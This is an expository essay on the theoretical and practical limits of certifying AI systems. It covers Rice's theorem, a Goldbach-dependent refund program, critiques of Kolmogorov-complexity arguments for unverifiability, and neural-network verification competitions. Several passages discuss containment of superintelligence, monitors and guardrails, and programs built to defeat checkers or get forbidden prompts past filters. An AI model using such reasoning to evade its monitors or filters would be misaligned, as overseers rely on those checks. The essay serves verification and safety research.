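The confirmable version also requires less than a company probably wants. A recorded approval for one claim doesn't show that the program then pays the right amount, or that it will ask for approval on the next claim. Somebody can prove that the requirement was met, but the rule-writer has to hope that meeting it makes wrong payments rare. If the goal is to ensure that something never happens, Pérez-Acle suggests approving only a checkable subset of programs, or blocking the forbidden action while the program runs.

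### A program that depends on an open problem

Pérez-Acle gives an example that any programmer could write in a few lines. It uses Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and pays $600 if it ever reaches an even number that is not such a sum. It obeys the refund limit if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

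Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 billion billion without finding an exception, but it was still unproved when Pérez-Acle published the example in November 2026. Testing the program does not help much. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, during which it examined every even number up to 2,000,004 and never took the forbidden action. In the same kind of test, a program that searched for a square of at least one million took the forbidden action at step 1,001.

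Certifying the Goldbach program requires a proof of the conjecture, which may well come. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). It showed that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, and the proof-checking software Lean confirmed the result. (A prime has one prime factor, itself, so Goldbach's conjecture would imply this.) If someone proves the full conjecture, a checker that accepts proofs could certify the program the same day. Better mathematicians, human or artificial, can keep adding to the programs that can be certified, but no single checker will ever cover them all.

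In practice, a refund office would reject the Goldbach program without waiting for a proof, because processing refunds doesn't require testing conjectures about primes.

### How often the difficulty arises

Pérez-Acle also tested a checker on ordinary programs, generating 2.2 million at random for a simple imaginary computer, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of them ever took the forbidden action. The checker ran each program for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and approved it if it had not taken the forbidden action by then.

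With a horizon of 8 steps, the checker caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions but wrongly approved 30.2% of the unsafe programs of 24 instructions. At 16 steps its worst error rate was 2.9%, and at 32 steps it was 0.2%. At 128 steps or more, it missed none. At every program length, half of the unsafe programs took the forbidden action within about their first six steps.

For the secrecy requirement, longer tests did not remove every error. At every horizon of 64 steps or more, the checker wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs wrongly rejected at the two longest horizons he analysed, 1,024 and 4,096 steps. Each program published the same endless sequence whatever the secret's value, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so one run was always ahead of the other when the checker stopped.

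Programs written to defeat a checker gave different results. In another experiment, Pérez-Acle gave eight checkers a time limit and built a program against each. Each program runs the checker on the program's own text, then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. One checker, which only ran the program for the whole time allowed, was always right. The other seven, including one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong about the programs built against them at every time limit. Pérez-Acle therefore calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical".

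The evidence for "not typical" is incomplete because Pérez-Acle's error rates exclude any program whose true status his methods could not settle, and a long-delayed violation would most likely be in one of those programs. He also notes that a different population of programs would give different rates. The refund agent's programs are not random, and a dishonest customer who can influence what the agent writes has a reason to make them deceptive.

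Theory does not settle the matter either, because the answer depends on the programming language. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, for one kind of Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape), a procedure can solve the halting problem for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the machines grow. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, explain that this is because the tape in that model has an end and most machines soon fall off it. They also consider languages into which programs from any other language can be translated with at most a constant increase in length. For these languages, every procedure gives a wrong answer or none on some fixed share of programs, however long the programs get. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs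 Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, reach a more reassuring result, but only by assuming a particular kind of probability distribution over running times.

### From every program to one program

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it does not rule out proving whether a particular program complies. For any one program, either a checker that always answers "complies" or one that always answers "does not comply" is correct. The difficulty is finding out which, and the theorem does not show that this is impossible for any particular system a developer wants to sell.

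Several papers on AI draw conclusions from the theorem about particular systems. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is impossible in principle. They reach this conclusion by assuming that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers care about particular programs and could build an AI not to run arbitrary ones. They added that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

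The objection is right, because engineers can prove things about the software on a particular laptop even though a laptop can run any program. But if a system really does run whatever program it receives, and has the power to do harm, a certifier can easily fail it, because some input will make it do harm. No checker can correctly sort all the possible inputs to such a system into harmful and harmless ones.

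Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in places. They write that undecidability does not mean that no program is predictable, and that their result shows that no single algorithm solves every case. A press release from the Max Planck Society, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, includes this qualification in its text but not in its headline. Alfonseca and colleagues also infer that even in the best case, people must accept a small but nonzero error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a checker that must answer yes or no about every program. But a checker can avoid approving harmful programs if it approves only those it has proved harmless, which means it may reject some harmless programs too.

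McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, states both of Rice's conditions and argues that "behavioral" governance of AI agents fails structurally. McCann defines such governance as a procedure that allows exactly the programs whose behaviour complies with a policy. Governance in this sense does fail, because it requires the right verdict on every program. The argument is weaker when McCann extends it to runtime monitors and content filters. A monitor that intercepts each payment only has to compare the amount with $500, not predict what the program will do. The theorem does not apply to a filter that examines a finished message, because the filter is not judging a program, although judging the message may be hard for other reasons. McCann proposes a boundary that every payment, email or database change must cross as an explicit request, which works because checking a request is much easier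 than predicting a program's behaviour.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, ask whether an AI system will keep its authorised goal forever. They consider any class of systems that contains, for every program, a system that simulates the program and switches goals if the program halts. By the usual reduction from the halting problem, no algorithm can judge every system in that class correctly. They argue that because complete certification in advance is impossible, oversight has to check systems during operation. That conclusion doesn't follow, since a developer may be able to prove that the one system it has built keeps its goal, and doesn't need to build one that switches goals when a simulated program halts.

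Li and colleagues have a better argument for checking from outside. A monitor that reads only the citing text cannot determine whether a cited work exists, because that depends on the published literature. This would be true even if every question about programs were decidable.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for university teaching, contains a useful test for such arguments, in which students ask which products make claims that would require deciding a behavioural property of arbitrary programs. A service that promises a correct verdict on any submitted agent makes such a claim, but the maker of the braking system does not, because it wants a certificate for one frozen network. The paper also suggests that guarantees about "aligned" AI can never be total, but the theorem shows this only for guarantees that have to cover every program.

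### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under strict definitions of all three terms. Their system receives a problem and either solves it or answers "don't know". It is safe if it never makes a false claim. This definition is close to soundness for a checker and does not concern physical harm. The system is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

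The simplest version of the proof concerns a system, A, that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. A has to decide whether a given program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A answers "it stops", the program loops forever. Otherwise, the program stops at once.

If A is safe, it cannot answer "it stops", because that answer would be false. The program therefore does stop, and anyone who accepts that A is safe has a short proof of this. Since A cannot give that answer, a human can provably solve a problem that A cannot, so by the definition A is not an AGI.

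The problem remains even if A can make uncertain predictions. Suppose that programs may make random choices, that A always finishes, and that any probability A gives that a program will stop is within 0.25 of the true probability. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, for at least one program that stops with a probability of at least 99%, A always answers "don't know".

The proofs are valid, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definition of AGI. A system could solve every problem anyone has ever faced and still fail to qualify because of one program built to contradict it. People would fail a similar test. A person could not correctly predict the behavior of a program that read that person's prediction and did the opposite, though a bystander could. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior, and that a system subject to their theorem could still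 solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The result means that even a checker everyone rightly trusts must withhold approval from some program that its users can prove compliant. The users can approve that program themselves or build a second checker that approves it, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that someone could then write a similar program for the second checker.

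## The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

The proofs so far concern programs, which may go on acting forever. A certifier often has to judge something much smaller, such as one braking decision in one traffic scene. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that even here, any fixed formal verifier must fail to verify some compliant decisions once they are complex enough, however much computing power it has. Hasan presents this claim as a corollary of a theorem, but although the theorem is correct, the claim does not follow from it.

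### Complexity as program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because the shortest way to produce them is usually to write them out. The reason is that there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand million-bit strings have a complexity below 999,990.

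Proving that a particular string is complex is much harder. A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules, and it is sound if it proves only true statements. In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every sound formal theory that includes basic arithmetic has a limit c such that it cannot prove "K(x) > c" for any string x, although infinitely many strings have complexity above c. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives the example of a random string whose complexity is almost certainly above 100,000, though neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it.

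Chaitin's proof is by contradiction. Suppose a sound theory could prove that some specific string has a complexity above a million bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this for some string, and print that string. The program has to contain the theory's rules and the number one million, which takes only 20 bits to write. If the whole program is 10,000 bits long, it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is impossible, so the theory has no such proof. Chaitin compared this to Berry's paradox, as Raatikainen (1998) recounts in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*. The paradox concerns "the first number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words", a phrase that itself names the number in far fewer.

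### Hasan's theorem

Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x = ⟨z, y, Π⟩, where z is the input, y the output and Π the policy. For the braking system, z could be a camera image with the car's speed, y the braking command, and Π a rule about stopping distance. P(x) is the statement that y satisfies Π on input z. The verifier is a sound formal theory T whose proofs a program can list. T certifies x if it proves P(x).

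Hasan then assumes that compliant interactions are plentiful, meaning that there is a constant d such that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the strings of length m comply. If d is 10, at least one string in 1,024 complies at those lengths. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have a complexity below m−d, so at least one compliant string of length m must have a complexity of m−d or more. Since m can be as large as we like, the complexity of compliant interactions has no upper bound. Hasan considers the assumption mild because even a simple policy allows a vast number of scenes and responses.

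The theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. The proof closely follows Chaitin's. If T could prove such a statement, a program could list T's proofs until it found a proof of one, then print x. The program's length would be a constant for the theory and search procedure, plus roughly log n to write down n. For large n this total is less than n, so K(x) would be less than n. But T is sound, so its proof implies that K(x) > n, which is a contradiction.

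From this Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions whose complexity exceeds a given bound.

### Why the corollary does not follow

A theory that proves "P(x) and K(x) > n" also proves "K(x) > n", which Chaitin had already shown to be impossible for large n. The result therefore doesn't depend on the policy. The same proof shows that no theory can prove "x equals itself and K(x) > n" for large n, even though a verifier can prove that x equals itself. The corollary is about proving "x complies" alone, which the theorem does not address.

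A simple policy shows that the corollary is false as a general claim. Suppose the policy limits the commanded speed to 30 km/h. The output is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the input is a camera recording of any length. A verifier can prove compliance for every compliant interaction by comparing the output with 30, even if the recording is noise that no short program could reproduce.

This policy meets Hasan's assumption. Of the 256 possible outputs, 31 comply, which is more than one in 16, so d only has to be 4 plus the fixed number of bits used to encode the policy. Compliant interactions can therefore be arbitrarily complex, and the verifier certifies all of them. It cannot prove how complex most of them are, but certifying compliance does not require that proof.

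The same is true of any policy that a program can check, provided the check always finishes. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, cite the standard result that every computation that finishes has a formal derivation recording it. A theory with basic arithmetic can therefore prove compliance in every compliant case, though longer inputs may need longer proofs.

Hasan's own example of a minimum stopping distance is of this kind. A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, so it can stop in time if the encoded scene has a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, but not 40. The calculation is the same however complicated the rest of the scene is. It does not show that the encoded distance is correct, but that depends on the sensors, not on Kolmogorov complexity.

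### Ten pounds of axioms

Chaitin once hoped for a similar principle. Raatikainen quotes him as wanting to say that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. This is false if a theorem's weight is its Kolmogorov complexity. Calude and Jürgensen's *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* gives a counterexample. Ordinary arithmetic proves every sentence of the form "n + 1 = 1 + n", and the complexity of these sentences grows without limit as n grows, because each contains a different number.

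Raatikainen argues that the principle confuses the complexity of a sentence with the complexity that the sentence attributes to something. A sentence can be complex because it contains a long random number, yet be easy to prove. Chaitin's theorem restricts only proofs that something is complex.

By 1992 Chaitin had retreated to the weaker claim that one cannot prove a theorem substantially more complex than the axioms "and know that one has done this". In *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, Salehi (2023) points out that this claim follows from Chaitin's theorem but is far from the original principle. Hasan's result needs the same qualification. A verifier may certify a very complex interaction, but it cannot also prove that the interaction is that complex.

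Calude and Jürgensen tried to repair the original principle by scoring a sentence by its complexity minus its length, so that it would not count as complex just because it contains a long number. Salehi shows that this version also fails. For any sentence S, the sentence "if a contradiction is true, then S" is a logical truth that every theory can prove. It is only slightly longer than S and about as complex, so its score is close to that of S. For any proposed limit, an S with a high enough score therefore gives a provable sentence above that limit.

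Hasan also explains the limit as a mismatch between the "descriptive capacity" of the theory and the information in the interaction, which suggests that a stronger verifier would have a higher threshold. But Raatikainen shows that Chaitin's limit does not measure a theory's strength, because the limit depends on how one numbers the possible programs. For any theory, some legitimate numbering makes the limit zero, so a certifier could not use such a threshold to compare two verifiers.

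### Attaching a proof to each output

As a remedy, Hasan proposes that the AI system attach to each output a proof, π, that the output complies. The verifier then only has to check π, which is often much easier than finding a proof.

Attaching a proof changes who has to find it, but does not enlarge the set of interactions that the verifier can certify. Hasan defined the verifier as a proof checker that certifies x when some valid proof of P(x) exists. If T cannot prove that an interaction complies, the AI system has no proof to attach. If every compliant interaction does have a proof, as with the speed limit, the original verifier could already certify them all.

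The AI system could use a stronger theory for the difficult cases, but someone would need a reason to trust the additional axioms. Kang and Kim require the theory to be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to prove. Otherwise, one could add "this output complies" as an axiom, and every output would have a proof of compliance.

### The same gap in an argument about guardrails

Hasan names Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) as a key inspiration. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that for any policy on what users may ask a chatbot, some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrails.

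Vassilev's proof has the same gap. The paper gives an example of a truth that a checker might have to prove, which is that a certain prompt violates the policy. In the proof, however, the unprovable truth is that every algorithm that outputs the prompt is longer than n bits. A filter can block the prompt without proving this statement about its complexity. For example, it can block every prompt that contains a banned phrase. The search program in the proof also goes through all the forbidden prompts up to each length, so as written it must already be able to tell which prompts are forbidden.

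Vassilev extends the claim to real chatbots, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. But a maximum length leaves only finitely many forbidden prompts, so a filter could in principle hold a list of them all. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) make this point about a model's outputs in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, and it applies equally to prompts. Such a list may be far too long to compile, and Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every possible prompt. Amer and colleagues add that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right filter for every maximum length, so a perfect filter may exist without anyone being able to find it.

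Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks and updating the policy to cover them. That advice is sensible even without the theorem, because attackers have so often gotten around guardrails.

Neither Hasan's paper nor Vassilev's appears to have received a published reply by early December 2026. Amer and colleagues do not set out to answer either paper, but they give a condition for perfect filtering. For a model that can produce every finite string, a filter that always finishes can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if the policy is decidable.

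### When a verifier must miss compliant cases

Hasan's conclusion is true for some policies, but for a different reason. Suppose the output y is a program, as it is for the refund agent, and the policy is that this program must never pay more than $500. Compliance with this policy is not confirmable, meaning that no procedure eventually confirms every compliant program without also confirming some noncompliant ones.

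Every sound verifier misses some compliant interactions above any given level of complexity, and therefore misses infinitely many. If a sound verifier certified every compliant interaction above some level, it could miss only simpler ones, and there are finitely many of those. Someone could in principle add the missing ones to the verifier as a list, and it would then confirm every case of compliance, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle uses the same argument to show that the omissions are infinite.

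If compliance is confirmable, some sound verifier certifies every compliant case. Hasan's corollary therefore holds for exactly those policies whose compliance is not confirmable. The complexity of an interaction is a poor guide to whether anyone can certify it. The program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is short but hard to certify, and a speed command of 20 km/h is easy to certify even if it comes with hours of random camera noise.

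Program length does matter in one of Pérez-Acle's results. A rulebook here is a checker that takes a program and a proposed certificate and always finishes by accepting or rejecting the certificate. Every sound rulebook fails to certify some compliant program that is only slightly longer than the rulebook itself.

We build the omitted program for the refund rule by putting the rulebook's checker inside a new program that can also read its own text. The new program tries every possible certificate in turn and pays $600 if the checker accepts one as showing that the new program never overpays.

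If the rulebook could certify the program, the program would eventually find the certificate and pay, so the rulebook would have certified a violation. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for the program, which means the search never ends, the program never pays anything, and it complies with the limit. If the checker is n bits long, the program is n bits plus a constant for the search and the payment.

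Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple sound checkers, one of which approves only programs whose text contains no forbidden instruction. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the rest of each program added 938 to 949 characters. No checker certified the program built against it, and none of the programs took the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

Users who know that the rulebook is sound can add the omitted program, but the enlarged rulebook then omits another, as with Panigrahy and Sharan's trusted system. Requiring every program to come with its own proof does not help, because Pérez-Acle's rulebooks already use certificates.

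A filter that blocks infinitely many permitted outputs may still block them rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any probability distribution over a model's outputs, some filter blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as we like. The filter passes only the permitted outputs in a finite set that covers nearly everything the model is likely to produce. Somebody still has to work out which outputs in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every finite set.

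## What exact verification of a neural network costs

The impossibility results so far concern programs with unlimited time and memory. Real computers have neither, so every question about a real AI system is decidable. A computer with m bits of memory and no outside input can be in at most 2^m states, so within 2^m steps it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Observing it for 2^m steps therefore shows everything it will ever do.

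But 2^m is huge even when m is modest. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters, has roughly 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A time limit helps more. If the company stops every program its refund agent writes once the program has run for T steps, a checker can find out whether a program overpays by running it for T steps with no access to real money. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows that any checker that is always right must still take about T steps on some short program. The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished well before the limit, the program would still have time to make the prediction false.

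If T is a second of computing, a single run is practical. Checking takes longer when a requirement covers many inputs, because a program that reads a 100-bit number has 2^100 possible runs. The braking network processes one image in a fraction of a second and always finishes, but nobody can try every image. Software that verifies neural networks therefore checks a whole region of inputs at once.

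### Searching the on/off patterns

Most research on exact verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs the total. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

A verification question consists of a network with fixed weights, a region of inputs and a forbidden region of outputs. Linear inequalities, such as "the speed is between 10 and 20 metres per second", define both regions. The network complies if no input in the region produces a forbidden output, and any that does is a counterexample.

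A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose its input x is a pedestrian's sideways distance from the middle of the lane, between −2 and 2 metres. The units compute a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(1 − x), and the network outputs a braking rate of 9 − a − b metres per second squared. The rate must be at least 5 for every x in the range. Once we fix which units are on, the formula no longer contains ReLUs, and finding its lowest value is routine.

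| Unit a | Unit b | Positions x | Braking | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | between −1 and 1 | 9 − (x + 1) − (1 − x) = 7 | 7 |
| on | off | 1 to 2 | 9 − (x + 1) = 8 − x | 6 |
| off | on | −2 to −1 | 9 − (1 − x) = 8 + x | 6 |
| off | off | none | – | – |

The braking never falls below 6, so the network complies. Four short calculations have settled the question for infinitely many positions.

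A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns. Many of them are impossible, like the one in the last row, and a good program can rule out large groups at once. But no known method does this quickly for every network. Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer of ReLUs. As with business processes, the only step sure to be quick is confirming a given counterexample, which is done here by running the network on it.

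The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each input represents a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Part of the network computes whether the formula is true, and the rest detects inputs strictly between 0 and 1 so that they cannot serve as counterexamples. The network then has a counterexample exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

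### Quick bounds

A faster method, bound propagation, calculates the range of each unit's output and passes these ranges forward through the network. In the example, x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so a lies between 0 and 3, and so does b. The braking is therefore at least 9 − 3 − 3 = 3. This bound is correct but too weak to show that the braking is at least 5, because the calculation ignores that a and b cannot both be large. The method therefore returns "unknown". It is sound but not complete.

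The best verifiers combine bounds with search. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. If we split the example at x = 0, then a is at most 3 and b is at most 1 on the right half, so the braking is at least 5. The left half is a mirror image, so one split completes the proof. On a hard problem, the verifier has to keep splitting, and the number of parts can double with each round until the verifier runs out of time.

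### One small network, applied again and again

Several times a second, a braking network reads the scene and issues a command, which changes the car's speed and therefore the next scene. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a simple version of this loop. A fixed ReLU network with at most four units in any layer takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four new ones, which become its next input. They ask whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a forbidden region.

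The difficulty depends on whether the number of steps is limited and how the limit is written. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, as a row of strokes, and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. The notation matters because theorists measure computing time relative to the length of the question. A limit of one million takes a million strokes in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a short question can be about a very long run. Mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists for NEXP-complete problems, but they have not proved this for NP-complete ones. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, which here means that violations can still be confirmed but no method can always confirm compliance.

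The proof makes the network imitate a Turing machine. Two of the four numbers store the machine's tape in their digits, and one of these also stores the machine's current state. Another number is scratch space, and the last is an alarm. The tape's two symbols become the digits 1 and 3 in base 4. Leaving out 0 and 2 creates gaps between valid numbers, which let a network whose output varies continuously read one digit at a time. Most starting points in an ordinary region are not valid tapes. If the network reads an invalid digit, the alarm rises above zero and stays there, and the run no longer counts as a violation.

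The imitation needs exact arithmetic because each move along the tape can multiply a number, and any rounding error in it, by 4. A chip that stores each number in the usual 32 bits can hold only about a dozen of these digits. Four such numbers have at most 2^128 combinations, so the question is decidable for a real chip, although there are too many combinations to try them all in practice. Bournez and colleagues expect the binary and unlimited versions to become easier for networks that never push nearby inputs further apart, but they have not proved this.

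The braking system has a short step limit. A five-second encounter, at 20 decisions a second, has 100 steps. Verifying it is like verifying a single network with 100 times as many layers, plus a model of how the car responds. Bournez and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the computation needed grows with depth or the number of steps, and that making a network narrow doesn't prevent this growth. Verifying even a single pass through a network four units wide is NP-complete.

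Some controllers, such as one that keeps a drone stable, have no natural last step. Engineers can still prove that a particular controller is safe forever by finding a set of safe states and showing that one step from any of them leads to a state in the set. A system that starts in the set then never leaves it, so the proof only has to cover one step. The undecidability result means that no procedure will find such a proof for every safe controller, but many controllers have one.

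The problem is more serious for an agent that can write files, because it can store notes and read them back later instead of encoding a tape in the digits of a number. Even if its language model is frozen, the model, the files and the loop together can carry out any computation that the model can direct step by step. If the number of steps and the size of the files have no limit, the agent is as hard to judge as an arbitrary program, and Rice's theorem applies. Limits make the question decidable again, but verification must then deal with the huge numbers of states described above.

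### From days to seconds

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Testing ten such requirements, some on all 45 networks, took 186 separate checks.

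The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same questions are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers that allows 116 seconds per question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions, usually within a few seconds each. They proved that 139 requirements hold and found inputs that violate the other 47. Exact verification is therefore practical for networks of this size.

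The competition also includes much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of questions about networks with as few as 100 parameters (the weights and constants) and as many as 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95%. The same tool won in 2026, answering 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The percentages are not comparable, because the competing teams vote each year on which sets belong in the main track, and in 2026 they added several harder ones.

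In 2026 a program called Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers, none of which the organisers marked wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Another new entry, SuperSimple, shows how much the search contributes, because it looks for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits the problem. It proved 544 requirements in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

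The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 sets show.

| Network | Parameters | Requirements proved | Counterexamples found | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
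| Photo classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photo classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 questions allow a change to only one pixel of an image. A small input region leaves most ReLUs fixed on or off, so the verifier has few cases to search. A certifier who reads that a network with 138 million parameters was verified should ask how large the input region was.

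Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers trained this way. One of them correctly classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs. For 66% of the set, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification is correct and stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network with the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, correctly classifies only 57%. Across all six networks, 5% of 60,000 questions were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

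### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the 2025 competition, the organisers checked counterexamples by running the network on them. They counted 62 wrong answers from three tools when a counterexample had to break the requirement exactly, and 495 from five tools when they allowed a discrepancy of one millionth. Most of the 495 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and whose developer warns that its "safe" verdicts are unsound. But NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, also gave wrong answers. It had come first on one set of 200 image questions by declaring 190 requirements proved, and 19 of those verdicts were wrong when the same discrepancy was allowed.

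The tolerance matters because computers round numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs for which a network violated a requirement on one machine but not on another. Most proofs model a network as an exact mathematical function, while the chip in a car computes an approximation of it. A certificate for the braking network should therefore cover that chip's arithmetic or leave a margin larger than any rounding error. The two-unit network above has such a margin, since its braking output never falls below 6 and the requirement is 5.

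In 2026 the organisers began counting a counterexample as proof of another tool's error only if it broke the requirement exactly on their reference software, though one that narrowly failed to break it still earned points. On 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 plus 17 is 51, at least one question must have received both a proof and a counterexample, and both earned points.

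Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the 2026 main track. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one. False proofs are more serious than false counterexamples because they could put an unsafe system on the road rather than just waste an engineer's time. They are also harder to detect. The right answer to most questions is unknown, so the organisers usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and there may be more false proofs than they counted.

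Two of the sets reduce this problem by using questions with planted answers. In 2025 one of them consisted of 50 pairs of a network and a requirement, each with a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while two other tools wrongly declared 18 and 12 of the requirements proved. A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to make each tool output a proof that a separate program can check. The certifier would then have to trust only the proof checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

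### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, which are networks built around an operation called attention that weighs the parts of an input against each other. Attention multiplies computed values together, so fixing an on/off pattern no longer turns the network into a linear formula. The hardness results of Bournez and colleagues cover ReLUs and most smooth alternatives but not attention, though this gap in the theory is no reason to think that transformers are easier to verify.

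The competition's vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. They sort small photographs into ten categories and get around 60% right. Their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. For each photograph, the requirement is that the network's answer stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1 step out of 255. The benchmark leaves out photographs for which a simple method quickly found a proof or a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 remaining requirements in 2025 and 123 in 2026.

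In 2026 ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs of all 200. This could be a real advance, but the test is weak evidence of one because its designers had removed nearly every photograph with a known counterexample. A tool that always answered "safe" would also have scored close to 200. Kaulen and colleagues had warned a year earlier that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, including three on ACAS Xu. Until someone checks its proofs, 123 is the safer figure.

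### The distance to large language models

Large language models commonly have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a million times as many as these vision transformers. They produce text one piece at a time, adding each piece to the next input, so generating a long answer requires a loop with thousands of steps. NeuralSAT, another tool in the competition, has developers who have begun work on methods for large GPT models. Better algorithms and hardware may narrow the gap, as they did for ACAS Xu.

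Even a faster verifier would need a precise statement of the property to check. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on five numbers, but nobody can write "a pedestrian is in front of the car" as inequalities about pixels. Researchers instead take photographs and check whether small changes to them alter the network's answer. In one competition set, a simplified object detector has to keep recognising an object in an image of 52 by 52 pixels, and α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. Each proof covers only small changes to one photograph, so it gives no assurance that the network will recognise a pedestrian who looks quite different.

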